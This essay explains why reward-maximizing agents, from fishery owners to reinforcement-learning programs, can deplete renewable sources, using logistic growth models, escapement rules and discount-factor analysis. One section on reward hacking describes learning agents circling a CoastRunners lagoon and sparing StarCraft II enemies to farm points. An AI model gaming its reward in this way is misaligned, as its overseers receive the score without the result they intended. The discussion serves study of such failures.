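# Why optimizing agents deplete the renewable processes that generate their reward

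## Rewards that come from a living source

A renewable resource, such as a fish stock, forest or pasture, replaces what people take from it as long as they leave enough behind. Depletion happens when people take so much that the source yields less from then on, and often their own income depends on that source. Economists have worked on the problem since the 1950s. It also arises for computer programs that learn to maximize a numerical reward, because the reward may come from a source that can be depleted, such as the hours people are willing to spend on an app or the answers volunteers write on a public forum. An "optimizing agent" is any decision-maker (a person, a firm, a program) that chooses its actions to make some quantity as large as possible.

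### A pond and its arithmetic

Take a pond, and an agent that earns one point for every fish it removes. Nothing else earns it anything.

The stock is the number of fish in the pond at a given moment. Regrowth is the number of births minus natural deaths in a year, and harvest is the number of fish the agent takes that year. Next year's stock is this year's stock plus regrowth minus harvest.

The pond's regrowth depends on its stock of fish. Say the pond can hold 1,000 fish. The stock doesn't grow when the pond is full, because food and space have run out, or when it is empty, because no fish remain to breed. In between, suppose that 100 fish add 36 a year, 500 add 100, and 900 add 36. These numbers follow the logistic curve, the textbook model of growth in a limited space. An agent that keeps the stock at 500 can take 100 fish a year indefinitely, but one that has let it fall to 100 can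 take only 36 a year without shrinking it further.

Depletion, then, occurs when harvesting reduces the stock to a level where later harvests are smaller than they could have been. Under this definition, a half-empty pond isn't necessarily depleted, because fishing it down from 1,000 fish to 500 raises the yearly catch it can support. Fishing it further down to 100 lowers that catch by 64 fish a year until the agent lets the pond recover.

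Unlike the pond, a coal seam does not regrow on any time scale that matters to a miner, so its owner can only decide how fast to use it up. Economists call such sources exhaustible. Using sunlight today has no effect on tomorrow's supply. With the pond, how much the agent leaves determines how much it can take later, so overuse can ruin a source that would otherwise have lasted indefinitely. Some sources are hard to classify. Groundwater refills quickly in some aquifers, but so slowly in others that it is effectively exhaustible.

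### The pond as a reinforcement-learning problem

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a loop between the agent and an environment. At each step, the agent observes the environment's state and acts. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a number that scores the result. The agent gradually shifts toward the actions that brought higher rewards.

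For the pond, the state is the number of fish in the water, the action is how many the agent tries to take, and the reward is how many it lands. *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (2022) describes a simulated fishery in these terms, with the harvest quota as the action and the actual catch as the reward. The catch can be smaller than the quota, since a quota of 300 in a pond of 200 fish brings in 200 at most. Often the agent cannot access the state directly and must work from an observation, such as a rough count.

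A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "take everything above 500 fish" or "take 150 every year, whatever the count". Training changes the policy, usually over many episodes, which are runs of limited length after which the environment resets to its starting state.

The agent's goal is a high return, meaning the sum of all its rewards over time, with later ones counting for less:

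return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. With γ = 0.95, a fish caught next year counts as 0.95 of a fish and one caught in ten years as about 0.60. With γ = 0, only the present catch counts. Since chance affects most environments, the agent maximizes the expected return, which is the average return over the possible outcomes.

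The stock itself is not part of that sum. A fish left in the water has value to the agent only through the later catches it makes possible, discounted by how long they take to arrive. Those catches are the only reason the agent would protect the pond.

### Depletion is a different failure from reward hacking

Most writing on how reward-maximizing programs go wrong concerns reward hacking, in which a program collects the reward without producing the result its designers intended. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They define hacking as optimizing a proxy reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward, which captures what the designers want. A proxy is "unhackable" if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. If the program may use any policy, including ones that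 choose at random, two reward functions can meet this condition only if one of them pays the same whatever happens. So almost every useful proxy is hackable in principle. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that whether a particular trained program does any harm is a separate question.

Suppose the pond's owner wants fish to eat, and a counter on the landing stage awards a point for each fish that passes it. An agent that repeatedly lands the same fish and returns it to the water is hacking the reward, because it earns points while the owner goes hungry, though the pond stays full. If the agent instead delivers every fish to the owner until none remain, it is not hacking the reward, since each point represents a fish the owner could eat, but there will be no more fish.

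Real programs have done something very close to the catch-and-release trick. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behavior by learning systems, two of which involve rewards that grow back. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent trained on the game's score found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. In a set of StarCraft II battles, researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. When one type of enemy could regenerate its shields, the agents learned to stop short of destroying these units, wait for the shields to recover, and hit them again.

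In both CoastRunners and StarCraft, the agents hacked the reward without depleting its source. The targets in CoastRunners come back however often the boat hits them. StarCraft is more telling because the agents could have destroyed their source of reward (a dead unit has no shields to damage). They instead kept the enemy alive, roughly as a sensible owner would manage the pond, because that earned the most reward.

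The two failures can also coincide. If the owner wanted the pond to stay full of fish for years, and rewarded each catch only because catches are easy to count, then emptying the pond is both depletion and a hack. They're still worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. A better counter on the landing stage would stop the catch-and-release trick, but it wouldn't stop an agent from taking every fish.

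### Data does not run out by being read

Text, images and other data seem at first to fit this picture poorly. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) starts from the observation that data is nonrival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. A kilogram of rice or an hour of an accountant's time can be used only once, but any number of firms or learning algorithms can use the same million labeled images at the same time without using them up.

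A company that has trained its model on all the text it can find has reached a limit, but it has not depleted anything, because the text remains as readable as before.

What can shrink is the supply of new data, because that comes from people. In Jones and Tonetti's model data is a by-product of activity: every time someone consumes a product, the act generates one more piece of data, as every mile in a car does for the maker of a self-driving system. On a forum where volunteers answer each other's questions, the stock in the pond's sense is the number of people willing to write, and the archive is only what they have produced so far. There are three ways to lose such a source:

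- The contributors stop, perhaps because nobody reads or thanks them any more.
- They, or the site that hosts them, withdraw access. Nonrival does not mean open to all, and Jones and Tonetti note that owners can encrypt data and keep others out.
- Something displaces them, for instance a program that answers the questions people used to bring to the forum.

Depletion is harder to prove for data than for fish, because catching a fish directly reduces the stock, while reading a page uses nothing up. Anyone who argues that AI developers are depleting a community of writers has to show that the use of the text, or the products built from it, changes how the writers behave. That is an empirical claim, and it could be true for some communities and false for others.

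### Why would an optimizer ruin its own source?

In the setup so far, an agent that counts future reward has good reason to look after the pond, even if it doesn't care about the fish. With γ at 0.95 and a full pond at the start, taking all 1,000 fish in the first year gives a total return of 1,000. Taking 500 in the first year and 100 in every later year gives 500 + 100 × (0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 500 + 1,900 = 2,400, well over twice as much.

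Simulations support this. The pond's numbers are those of a fishery in Rawat (2026), *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, multiplied by a hundred. Rawat ran several kinds of agent for 500 steps each, with a discount factor of 0.95 and random noise in the stock's growth. One agent maximized the current step's profit and ignored the stock. On the pond's scale, it took 150 fish a year, which was the most the simulation allowed and 50% more than regrowth can ever replace. At first it earned more than a planner that knew the growth equation exactly. Within about fifteen steps it had collapsed the stock, and for the rest of the run it caught only what the noise put back, earning about a sixth of the planner's profit per step.

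Two other agents had to estimate from experience how fast the stock grew and how large it could get, and they planned ahead using those estimates. Over the whole run they fell short of the planner's total by only about 13 and 15 units of profit, while the greedy agent fell short by 753. A cautious rule that always took half the best sustainable harvest never endangered the stock but fell short by 447, so too much restraint also reduces profit. Rawat deliberately made the test favorable to the planning agents, which had the right form of growth equation from the start, and the greedy agent was designed to be greedy. The result is therefore little evidence of how often learning systems turn out greedy, but it does show that learning and foresight together can be enough to sustain a stock.

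Lapeyrolerie and colleagues got a similar result with an agent that had no model of the fish population and learned to set quotas by trial and error in a simulation. Its total reward over 100 runs was indistinguishable from that of the mathematically optimal policy, and it left slightly more fish in the water than the optimum required. They then gave it the record of Argentine hake, a stock that declined markedly between 1986 and 2014. In most of those years the agent's quotas were much lower than the actual catches, and after enough decline it would have closed the fishery, though nobody can say whether the hake would have recovered.

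The point has a longer history among economists. Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, held that private property, "or something formally like it", averts the tragedy when people take food from a commons. Five years later the mathematician Colin Clark objected that a single owner who maximizes profit "might actually prefer extermination to conservation". Quentin Grafton, Tom Kompas and Ray Hilborn replied to Clark in 2007, and the University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007) summarizes their case. They argued that scarce fish cost more to catch, in fuel, labor and time at sea, so profits turn negative long before the last fish is caught. In the four fisheries they examined, boats needed 20 to 30 percent less effort to land the same or a slightly smaller catch once the stock had reached the level that maximizes profit.

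This is a good reply for trawlers, but it depends on that rising cost. The agent at the pond earns a point per fish and has no fuel to buy, so no rising cost slows it down, and many artificial reward functions are probably closer to the pond than to the trawler. Patience doesn't always prevent extinction either. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) shows that if a stock needs some minimum size to survive and starts out small enough, a sole owner can do best by harvesting it to extinction at any discount rate. The simplest case is a pond already below the minimum, where the fish will die out anyway and sparing them gains nothing.

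Outside such cases a patient agent that alone controls the pond, and knows how it grows, should keep it. Yet plenty of real stocks are in poor shape. MSC (2026), the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fisheries, cites the latest United Nations figure: 62.4 percent of the assessed marine stocks count as biologically sustainable, against 64.5 percent in the previous report, which used a different method. Effectively managed fisheries tend to have healthy stocks, the council adds, so the cause can hardly be fishing for profit as such. One or more of the conditions for looking after the source must be failing. There are five main ways for that to happen:

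- Impatience: if next year's fish count for little, emptying the pond now beats waiting for it to regrow.
- Rivals: when several agents fish the same pond (a common-pool game, in the language of economics), a fish that one of them spares may simply end up in another's net.
- Misleading measurements: the agent's catch, or its count of the fish, can hold steady while the stock falls.
- Training that hides the damage: if every episode ends and the pond refills before the shortage arrives, the agent never experiences the cost of overfishing.
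- The option of moving on: an agent that can leave for another pond, or put its earnings into something that grows faster than fish, loses little when this one is empty.

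## How a steady harvest becomes a collapse

Each of these failures leads an agent to take too much. The damage depends a good deal on how the agent sets its harvest. An agent that takes the same number of fish every year can empty a pond where one that takes a constant share would only earn a little less.

### The most a pond can replace

With harvesting included, the equation for logistic growth is:

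dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − H

N is the stock, dN/dt is its rate of change, and H is the harvest per year. K is the carrying capacity, the level at which an unharvested stock stops growing. The intrinsic growth rate, r, is the stock's growth rate per fish when the pond is nearly empty and food is plentiful. As the pond fills, the factor (1 − N/K) reduces that growth toward zero. Fisheries scientists have used this model since *Some aspects of the dynamics of populations important to the management* (Schaefer, 1954) applied it to Pacific halibut and California sardine.

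The stock holds steady when regrowth equals harvest, so the largest harvest that can last is the peak of the regrowth curve, rN(1 − N/K). The curve's slope, r(1 − 2N/K), is zero at N = K/2, where regrowth is rK/4. This is the maximum sustainable yield, which fisheries managers around the world adopted as a target after the Second World War.

From here on, r is 0.5 a year and K is 1,000 fish, so the stock grows slightly faster than in the earlier pond. The maximum sustainable yield is 125 fish a year, from a stock of 500.

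### A fixed quota has a point of no return

Suppose the agent takes 120 fish every year, a little under the maximum. Regrowth equals 120 at two stock levels, 600 and 400, but only 600 is stable. At 650 fish, regrowth is about 114, so the stock falls back toward 600. At 550, regrowth is about 124, so the stock climbs back. At 350, regrowth is again about 114, but here the stock falls further below 400, and a smaller stock regrows even more slowly. Below 400, the collapse threshold for this quota, the stock shrinks to nothing unless the agent takes less.

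A single bad year can push the stock below the level where regrowth covers the quota. Suppose disease kills 220 of the 600 fish. The remaining 380 regrow by about 118 a year, only two short of the quota of 120. Cutting the quota to 115 immediately would save the stock. If the agent keeps taking 120, the fish run out in about 20 years, and the last 200 disappear in the final three.

In general, the two levels are (K/2)(1 ± √(1 − 4H/rK)), and they move together as the quota rises:

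| Yearly quota | Stable stock | Collapse threshold | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 800 | 200 | 600 |
| 100 | 724 | 276 | 447 |
| 120 | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| 124 | 545 | 455 | 89 |
| 125 | 500 | 500 | 0 |

The last few fish added to the yearly catch therefore reduce the safety margin the most. Raising the catch from 120 to 125 adds only about 4 percent but removes the whole margin.

Ryzhenkov's *Shedding Light on the Harvesting Control Rules in Abstract Bioeconomic Models* shows that the pond also takes longer to recover from small disturbances as the quota nears the maximum. With these numbers, a disturbance takes 3 years to shrink to about a third of its size at a quota of 80, 10 years at 120 and 22 years at 124. Only someone who is counting the fish could use slow recovery as an early warning.

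The Peruvian anchovy fishery, the largest in the world in the early 1970s, had a bad year of this kind. According to QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Fishery Management*, its managers relied on sustainable-yield calculations that left out El Niño, the periodic warming that disrupts the currents the anchovy depend on. When a strong El Niño arrived in 1972–73, the stock, already heavily fished, collapsed.

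### Forty-three years of full catches

Now let the agent take 130 a year, starting from 600 fish. No stock level can replace that many, so there is no stable point and the pond must eventually empty. Ryzhenkov derives the time this takes:

T = (1/ra) × [arctan((N₀/K − ½)/a) + arctan(1/(2a))], where a = √(H/rK − ¼)

N₀ is the starting stock. Here a is 0.1 and T comes to about 43 years.

| Year | Stock | Regrowth per year | Catch per year |
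| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 600 | 120 | 130 |
| 16 | 500 | 125 | 130 |
| 31 | 400 | 120 | 130 |
| 38 | 300 | 105 | 130 |
| 41 | 200 | 80 | 130 |
| 42 | 100 | 45 | 130 |
| 43 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent's reward, shown in the last column, is the same in year 42 as in year 0, so an agent that judges its policy by past reward has no reason to change it until the fish are gone. Comparison with a more careful agent doesn't help either, because an agent that takes 120 a year from the same starting stock earns less every year for 43 years, and its running total only catches up around year 47.

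The decline in the stock column warns of the collapse. Until year 31, the agent could stop the decline by cutting its catch by about 8 percent, to just under 120. By year 41 it would have to cut the catch by almost 40 percent, and a year or so later by about 65 percent.

How long the full catches last depends on how far the quota exceeds the maximum. At a quota of 150, the same pond lasts only 14 years. Ryzhenkov's figures imply that a full pond would support a constant catch of 125.05, barely above the maximum, for about 620 years. But if the agent starts with that catch and raises it by 1 percent a year, the pond is empty in about 25 years. The rising catch is probably the more relevant case for an optimizer, since an agent that keeps finding slightly better ways to fish will also see its reward rise every year until the fish run out.

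### Taking a share instead of a number

Suppose the agent instead takes a fixed fraction q of the fish in the pond, so that H = qN. A fleet does roughly this when it spends the same number of days at sea each year and its catch is proportional to the fish available. Setting regrowth equal to harvest gives r(1 − N/K) = q, so the stock settles at K(1 − q/r) and the yearly catch is qK(1 − q/r).

| Fraction taken each year | Stock settles at | Catch per year |
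| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 600 | 120 |
| 0.25 | 500 | 125 |
| 0.30 | 400 | 120 |
| 0.40 | 200 | 80 |
| 0.45 | 100 | 45 |

At q = 0.3 the agent is overfishing, but it still earns 120 a year from a stock of 400. This stock is stable because the agent takes a fixed fraction of it, so the catch shrinks when the stock does. If the stock drops to 350, the agent takes 105 while the pond regrows about 114, and the stock recovers. With a fixed quota of 120, any drop below 400 would lead to collapse, because the catch would then exceed the regrowth.

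The agent's reward also becomes informative, because the agent can see from its own catches that the stock is shrinking. When it starts taking 30 percent from a pond of 600, its catch begins at a rate of 180 fish a year and falls toward 120. Too much effort can still destroy the stock, but the catch dwindles along the way. *A Logistic-Harvest Model with Allee Effect under Multiplicative Noise* (2020) gives the condition for extinction as a harvested fraction greater than r, which is 0.5 here.

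QuantEcon compared the two rules in a simulation with the same r and K. Each fishery started with a stock of 500 tonnes, and random shocks made growth about 15 percent better or worse in a typical year. Without shocks, both rules produce the same catch. Over 100 years with shocks, 68.5 percent of the 2,000 fisheries that took a constant 125 tonnes collapsed, while none of the 2,000 that took a constant 25 percent did. The comparison disadvantages quotas, since a quota set at the maximum leaves no margin, and a lower one would do better.

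### When a small stock shrinks by itself

In the logistic pond, the stock always recovers if fishing stops. The fewer fish there are, the faster each one multiplies, so a stock of 100 left alone returns to 500 in under four and a half years. The lingcod of the US Pacific coast recovered in a somewhat similar way. QuantEcon describes how nearly three decades of overfishing cut the stock to about 27 percent of the level that supports the maximum yield. Managers cut catches sharply in 1999, and by 2004 the stock had passed the maximum-yield level, helped by an unusually large number of young fish.

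Some populations do worse per head when they are small. Ecologists call this the Allee effect, and fisheries scientists call it depensation. *Ten principles from evolutionary ecology essential for effective marine conservation* lists several causes. Abalone and sea urchins barely move, so when they are sparse, many of their eggs go unfertilized. Fish that school for defense become easier prey as the school thins out. Depensation is critical when it makes a small stock shrink even without fishing.

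The textbook chapter *Biomass* models this by adding a minimum viable stock to the growth curve. With a minimum of 200 fish, for example:

regrowth = N(N − 200)(1 − N/1,000)/800

Growth per fish now peaks at 20 percent a year, when the pond holds 600 fish. It is zero at 200 fish and negative below that, so a pond of 100 fish loses about 11 a year even without fishing.

In this pond, taking a fixed fraction is no longer safe. An agent that takes 15 percent a year can harvest 120 fish annually from a stable stock of 800, but at that rate the stock now collapses if it falls below 400. If the agent's share rises above 20 percent, the stock declines from any level. If the agent notices when 300 fish are left and returns to 15 percent, the stock keeps falling, because at that size it grows by only 8.75 percent a year. The stock recovers only if the agent takes less than that. Below 200 fish, the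 stock shrinks even with no harvest, and someone would have to restock the pond.

Even without an Allee effect, a population can collapse at one harvest rate and recover only at a lower one. *Collapse and recovery times in non-linear harvesting with demographic stochasticity* (2019) finds this in a population with logistic growth when the catch is not proportional to the stock and few newcomers arrive from elsewhere. Between those two rates, the population can settle at either a high or a low level, depending on its starting size.

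It is less clear how common critical depensation is in real fish. In *Marine Fish Population Collapses*, Hutchings and Reynolds (2004) found a median decline of 83 percent from known historic levels across more than 230 breeding populations. Most showed little or no recovery up to 15 years after a collapse. This lack of recovery is consistent with an Allee effect, but continued fishing or a changed environment could also cause it.

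Perälä, Hutchings and Kuparinen (2022), in *Allee effects and the Allee-effect zone in northwest Atlantic cod*, tested for the effect directly in a cod stock off southern Newfoundland, using estimates of adult and young fish from 1959 to 2017. Models that allowed for an Allee effect fitted the data much better than those that did not. The estimated onset was surprisingly high, at about 45 percent of the largest spawning stock on record, although tighter limits on the models' parameters lowered the estimate by more than a quarter. Below that level the stock recovers more slowly than standard models predict, but it does not necessarily shrink in the absence of fishing, so this is good evidence for depensation but not for critical depensation.

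A broader survey suggests that most stocks are closer to the logistic pond. Keith, Bowlby and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics and recovery potential of exploited marine teleosts*, reconstructed yearly growth for 77 stocks and found that it usually rose as numbers fell. They rated 88 percent of them as having moderate or high potential to double within 20 years if fishing stopped. Their method somewhat favors this result, because a stock at its lowest recorded level can only have held steady or grown afterwards. Still, of the 66 stocks that had dropped below 40 percent of their maximum, 7 had estimated growth below replacement at the 40 percent mark even without fishing. Three of the 7 were cod stocks in the northwest Atlantic, while cod around mainland Europe had high recovery potential.

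So critical depensation is probably the exception among commercial fish. A fixed quota can cause a collapse without it, since the threshold at 400 appears in a pond with ordinary biology.

### What the equation leaves out

The logistic model describes a stock with one number and its growth with two constants, but real growth is much less regular. Keith and colleagues found that, with fishing included, the median yearly change in a stock was a decline of about 3 percent, and that rare years with very many young fish kept most stocks going. Without fishing, the median would have been growth of about 9 percent, so a typical year does leave some fish to catch. But an agent that based its harvest on a bumper year would take far too many fish in the ordinary years that followed. *Coexistence, extinction, and optimal harvesting in discrete-time stochastic population models* (2019) also proves that,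 for growth curves shaped like the logistic one, random fluctuations always lower the average long-run catch from harvesting a constant fraction of the stock.

The model also treats all fish as equal. Two ponds of 500 fish will regrow at very different rates if most of the fish in one are too young to breed. Fishing changes this mix of ages. In the stocks that Keith and colleagues studied, the parents were younger on average with fishing than without it. The number of fish can therefore stay steady while the stock's capacity to replace itself declines.

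Finally, r and K depend on other species. Natural mortality rose sharply in many northwest Atlantic cod stocks after they collapsed in the early 1990s, in some cases apparently because seals were eating more of the cod. Kuparinen and Hutchings (2014), in *Increased natural mortality at low abundance can generate an Allee effect*, showed that higher adult mortality at low numbers can by itself turn ordinary growth into an Allee effect. A harvest limit based on a stock's healthy years would then be too high after a collapse.

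## When a patient-looking agent prefers to liquidate

Starting from 600 fish, an agent that takes 130 a year runs out after about 43 years, while one that takes 120 can continue indefinitely. Which quota is worth more depends on how heavily the agent discounts later catches. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the sustainable quota has the higher present value (the value today of all future catches). Above about 5.9 percent, the quota of 130 has the higher present value, so an agent can choose it even when it knows exactly when the fish will run out.

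A discount rate of 5.9 percent corresponds to a γ of about 0.94, which looks fairly patient. But fixed quotas are crude, because a sole owner who knows the growth curve can adjust the catch every year. The best adjustable plan may or may not leave any fish.

### How many fish to leave

Suppose the agent finds y fish each year, takes some and leaves s, which is called the escapement. By the next year, the s fish have become f(s), which includes both the survivors and the regrowth.

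Leaving one more fish costs the agent one point now. Next year the pond then holds f′(s) more fish than it otherwise would, where f′(s) is the slope of f. The agent can catch all of these extra fish, which makes them worth γf′(s) today. It should therefore keep adding to the escapement while γf′(s) is above 1, and stop at the level s* where

f′(s*) = 1/γ

Looking only one year ahead overlooks nothing here. The full return, rearranged, is

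y₀ + [γf(s₀) − s₀] + γ[γf(s₁) − s₁] + γ²[γf(s₂) − s₂] + …

Each bracket contains only one year's escapement, so the agent can maximize every bracket by choosing the same s* each year. The agent takes any surplus above s* at once and, if the stock is below s*, takes nothing until it recovers.

With logistic growth, f(s) = s + rs(1 − s/K), and the slope is 1 + r(1 − 2s/K). Since 1/γ equals 1 + δ, where δ is the discount rate per step, the condition becomes

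s* = (K/2)(1 − δ/r)

The escapement depends on the discount rate relative to the growth rate. With no discounting, the agent leaves half the carrying capacity, the stock that gives the maximum sustainable yield. Once δ reaches r, it leaves nothing. For a slow-growing pond with r = 0.05 per step and room for 1,000 fish, the rule gives:

| γ | δ per step | Fish left | Lasting catch per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
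| 0.999 | 0.10% | 490 | 12.5 |
| 0.99 | 1.01% | 399 | 12.0 |
| 0.98 | 2.04% | 296 | 10.4 |
| 0.97 | 3.09% | 191 | 7.7 |
| 0.96 | 4.17% | 83 | 3.8 |
| 0.95 | 5.26% | 0 | 0 |

Starting from a full pond, the agent with γ = 0.99 takes 601 fish immediately and 12 per step from then on, for a return of about 1,788. Emptying the pond immediately would return 1,000. For an agent with γ = 0.95, the first plan returns only about 829, so that agent empties the pond. No other plan would return more, because the remaining fish increase by at most 5 percent per step and this agent needs 5.26 percent to offset discounting.

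An agent with γ = 0.95 did look after the pond in the opening example, where r was 0.4 and the rule has it leave 434 fish. The agent is equally patient in both ponds, but the fish population grows at a different rate in each.

Any discounting causes some depletion, since it puts s* below K/2 and the lasting catch below the maximum. At γ = 0.99 the loss in catch is about 4 percent, which hardly matters, but it becomes serious as δ approaches r. The agent with γ = 0.96 plans to maintain a stock of 83 fish, and a pond with an Allee effect might not sustain a stock that small.

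### Clark's case for profitable extinction

Economists reached this result by thinking about investments. Perrings and Kinzig (2018), in *Biological Conservation and Economic Theory*, trace it to Harold Hotelling's 1931 analysis of mines. A mine owner leaves ore in the ground only if its value there rises as fast as money would grow elsewhere. A living stock can gain value in two ways, so the owner is indifferent between keeping and selling when

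growth in price + growth in numbers = return on other assets

If a whale population grows by 5 percent a year and bonds pay 8 percent, an owner who cares only about money sells the whales and buys bonds, unless the price of whales is rising by at least 3 percent a year.

In 1973, Colin Clark turned this into a result about extinction. Struben's *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources* quotes his finding that maximizing present value leads to extinction whenever the discount rate exceeds twice the population's maximum reproductive potential, which is r in the pond. The pond needed a discount rate of only r. The difference comes from harvesting costs. If animals get harder to catch as they become scarce, sparing one has two benefits, since it breeds and makes the others cheaper to catch. Provided that costs climb ever more steeply as the stock shrinks but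 never reach the price, the second benefit adds at most another r to the return from waiting, so a discount rate above 2r outweighs both.

The argument for liquidation requires that even the last animals sell for more than they cost to catch. Clark stressed this condition himself in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973), as Sinn points out in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction* (1982).

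Clark's example was the blue whale. Struben's model puts the whale's maximum reproductive potential at about 10 percent a year. If whales cost nothing to catch, a sole owner would hunt them to extinction at any discount rate above 10 percent. If the cost of catching them rises as they become scarcer but stays below the price, a discount rate of 20 percent would be enough to lead to extinction. Between those two rates, the outcome depends on the costs. Perrings and Kinzig add that Clark assumed the whales' value would not rise to offset their slow growth, so only the increasing cost of reaching the last whales could protect them. Struben complains that people widely cite this theoretical result as the truth, although real owners change their views over time and aren't perfectly rational.

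The pond's reward of one point per fish fits Clark's assumptions better than whaling does, since it doesn't rise as the fish become rare.

### What can protect the stock from its owner

The economist Vernon Smith's model implied that a sole owner should harvest a sufficiently slow-growing species to extinction. Sinn's reply shows how much this result depends on costs. Smith had assumed that each additional fisherman catches less than the one before, which in his model means a small enough crew can always make a profit, however few fish remain. Sinn found little reason for that assumption in a large ocean. If the catch per fisherman depends instead on how many fish there are, and falls to zero as they vanish, fishing becomes unprofitable while some fish remain.

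For instance, suppose that in a full pond of 1,000 fish, catching one costs a quarter of its price, and that this cost doubles whenever the stock halves. At 250 fish the cost equals the price, so no owner would fish below that level for profit, at any discount rate.

Sinn names two exceptions. The first is animals that stay easy to catch because they gather in groups, so a fleet fishing for Peruvian anchovy may stay profitable until the last catch. The second is a species whose minimum viable population is larger than the stock at which fishing stops being profitable. Boats can then push the species below that minimum while still making money, and it dies out even without further fishing.

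*Economics of overexploitation revisited* (Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn, 2007) also centers its reply to Clark on costs. In all four fisheries it examined, the stock with the highest discounted profit was larger than the stock with the maximum sustainable yield. The University of Washington's account lists two tunas, a prawn and orange roughy. Orange roughy is the most telling case because it is long-lived and grows slowly, much like the animals Clark worried about.

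Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010), in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, still maintained that fears of extinction under private ownership are "not baseless". Kompas, Hilborn and Grafton replied in a comment on that paper that nobody can presume extinction, even when a stock grows very slowly and its owner has a much higher discount rate. Grafton, Kompas and colleagues (2010), in *Maximum economic yield*, also found that the most profitable stock level was a sustainable target under a wide range of conditions, including some discount rates above the intrinsic growth rate.

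Both sides can be right, because Clark's result depends on the last fish still being worth catching. Grafton and colleagues give good reasons to think that for many ocean fish it isn't, but their evidence has little bearing on herd animals.

Olson and Roy (1996), in *On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Nonconcave Production*, put the effect of costs into the escapement rule itself. When the reward depends on the stock as well as the catch, a steady stock must satisfy

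f′(s*) × (1 + value of one more fish in the stock / value of one more fish caught) = 1/γ

The extra factor is at least 1, so it works like faster growth. The benefit can come from lower costs, or from people who value the animals alive. In one of Olson and Roy's numerical examples, an additional unit of stock never raises growth by more than 37 percent. At a discount rate of 45 percent, the owner should still conserve a stock that starts out large, but harvest a small one to extinction. At 47 percent, the owner should conserve only stocks of intermediate size, and harvest both small and very large ones to extinction. An owner with a very large stock would harvest so much at first that the remainder would be too small to be worth keeping, so it is better to take everything at once.

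The starting stock also matters in models where each extra fish in a year's catch adds less benefit than the one before. In *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979) found that a discount rate above the species' growth potential makes extinction optimal only when the starting stock is small. In a later note, Cropper derives the stock size that divides extinction from survival for a species with no minimum viable size. An owner who starts below it fishes the species to extinction because the stock would take too long to build up, while one who starts above it maintains a lasting stock because plentiful fish raise the benefit from every year's harvest. Diminishing benefits alone don't produce this result, since Olson and Roy observe that when the reward depends only on the catch, its shape has little influence on whether the stock survives.

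So an owner who would have kept a healthy stock may rationally fish a damaged one to extinction. Cropper suggests that open access could cause the initial damage, in which case giving the fishery to a single owner afterwards would be too late to save the stock.

When growth is random, an agent that earns one point per fish can more or less use the average growth curve in the escapement rule. But if an agent minds a lean year more than it enjoys a good one, whether the stock survives also depends on how bad the lean years are and how strongly the agent dislikes them, not just on how average growth compares with the discount rate.

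### From discount rates to discount factors

In reinforcement learning, people often describe the discount factor γ by its effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is the sum of the weights the agent gives to present and future steps. An agent with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 steps, and one with γ = 0.95 has 20. In a pond where a spared fish adds at most 5 percent per step (r = 0.05), the additions take at least 20 steps to total one fish. The horizon also counts the present step, when a spared fish adds nothing, so the agent keeps some fish only if its horizon is longer than 21 steps. In general, the horizon has to exceed 1 + 1/r.

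An agent's horizon is measured in steps, however, while fish grow over days and years. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the discount factor is sensitive to how finely the designer divides time, for the same reason that annual interest rates are larger than monthly ones. An agent with γ = 0.99, a common choice that sounds patient, values a fish next year at 99 percent of a fish today if it acts once a year. If it acts once a day, it values next year's fish at only 0.99³⁶⁵, or less than 3 percent, of a fish today.

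The daily agent would empty both the slow pond and the fast one, where r = 0.4 a year. An agent that acts daily needs a γ above roughly 0.99986 to keep any fish in a pond whose stock grows by 5 percent a year. A designer who makes an agent act more often without adjusting γ makes it much less patient, perhaps without noticing. Even small changes near 1 matter, since Pitis calculates that increasing γ from 0.990 to 0.991 raises the value of a constant stream of rewards by more than 10 percent.

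An agent with γ = 0 takes every fish it can unless costs make the next catch unprofitable. In Sinn's kind of fishery, that would happen when the stock fell to 250 fish, the same level that competing boats reach under open access. *The Conservation and Exploitation of Vulnerable Resources* credits Clark with showing that open access gives the same outcome as an infinite discount rate, and that maximizing sustainable yield corresponds to a zero rate.

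The zero-rate case has its own version in reinforcement learning. An average-reward agent maximizes its reward per step over the long run:

average reward = limit of (r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T)/(T + 1) as T grows

In the slow pond, such an agent would hold the stock at 500 and catch 12.5 fish per step. Emptying the pond earns 1,000 points once, which adds nothing to the average over an endless run.

Under this objective, no finite stretch of time affects the score, so a policy that wastes the first thousand years scores as well as one that fishes sensibly from the start. The standard theory also assumes that the long-run outcome doesn't depend on the starting state. That assumption fails if the fish can die out for good, because an agent that starts with no fish averages zero reward whatever it does.

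### Is the discount factor a preference?

A human owner's discount rate usually reflects something outside the pond, such as the interest on money in the bank. A program with γ = 0.95 has no such outside investment. Its designer may have chosen the number to express how much fish caught later should count, or because it made training work better. Researchers disagree about which of these roles a discount factor should have.

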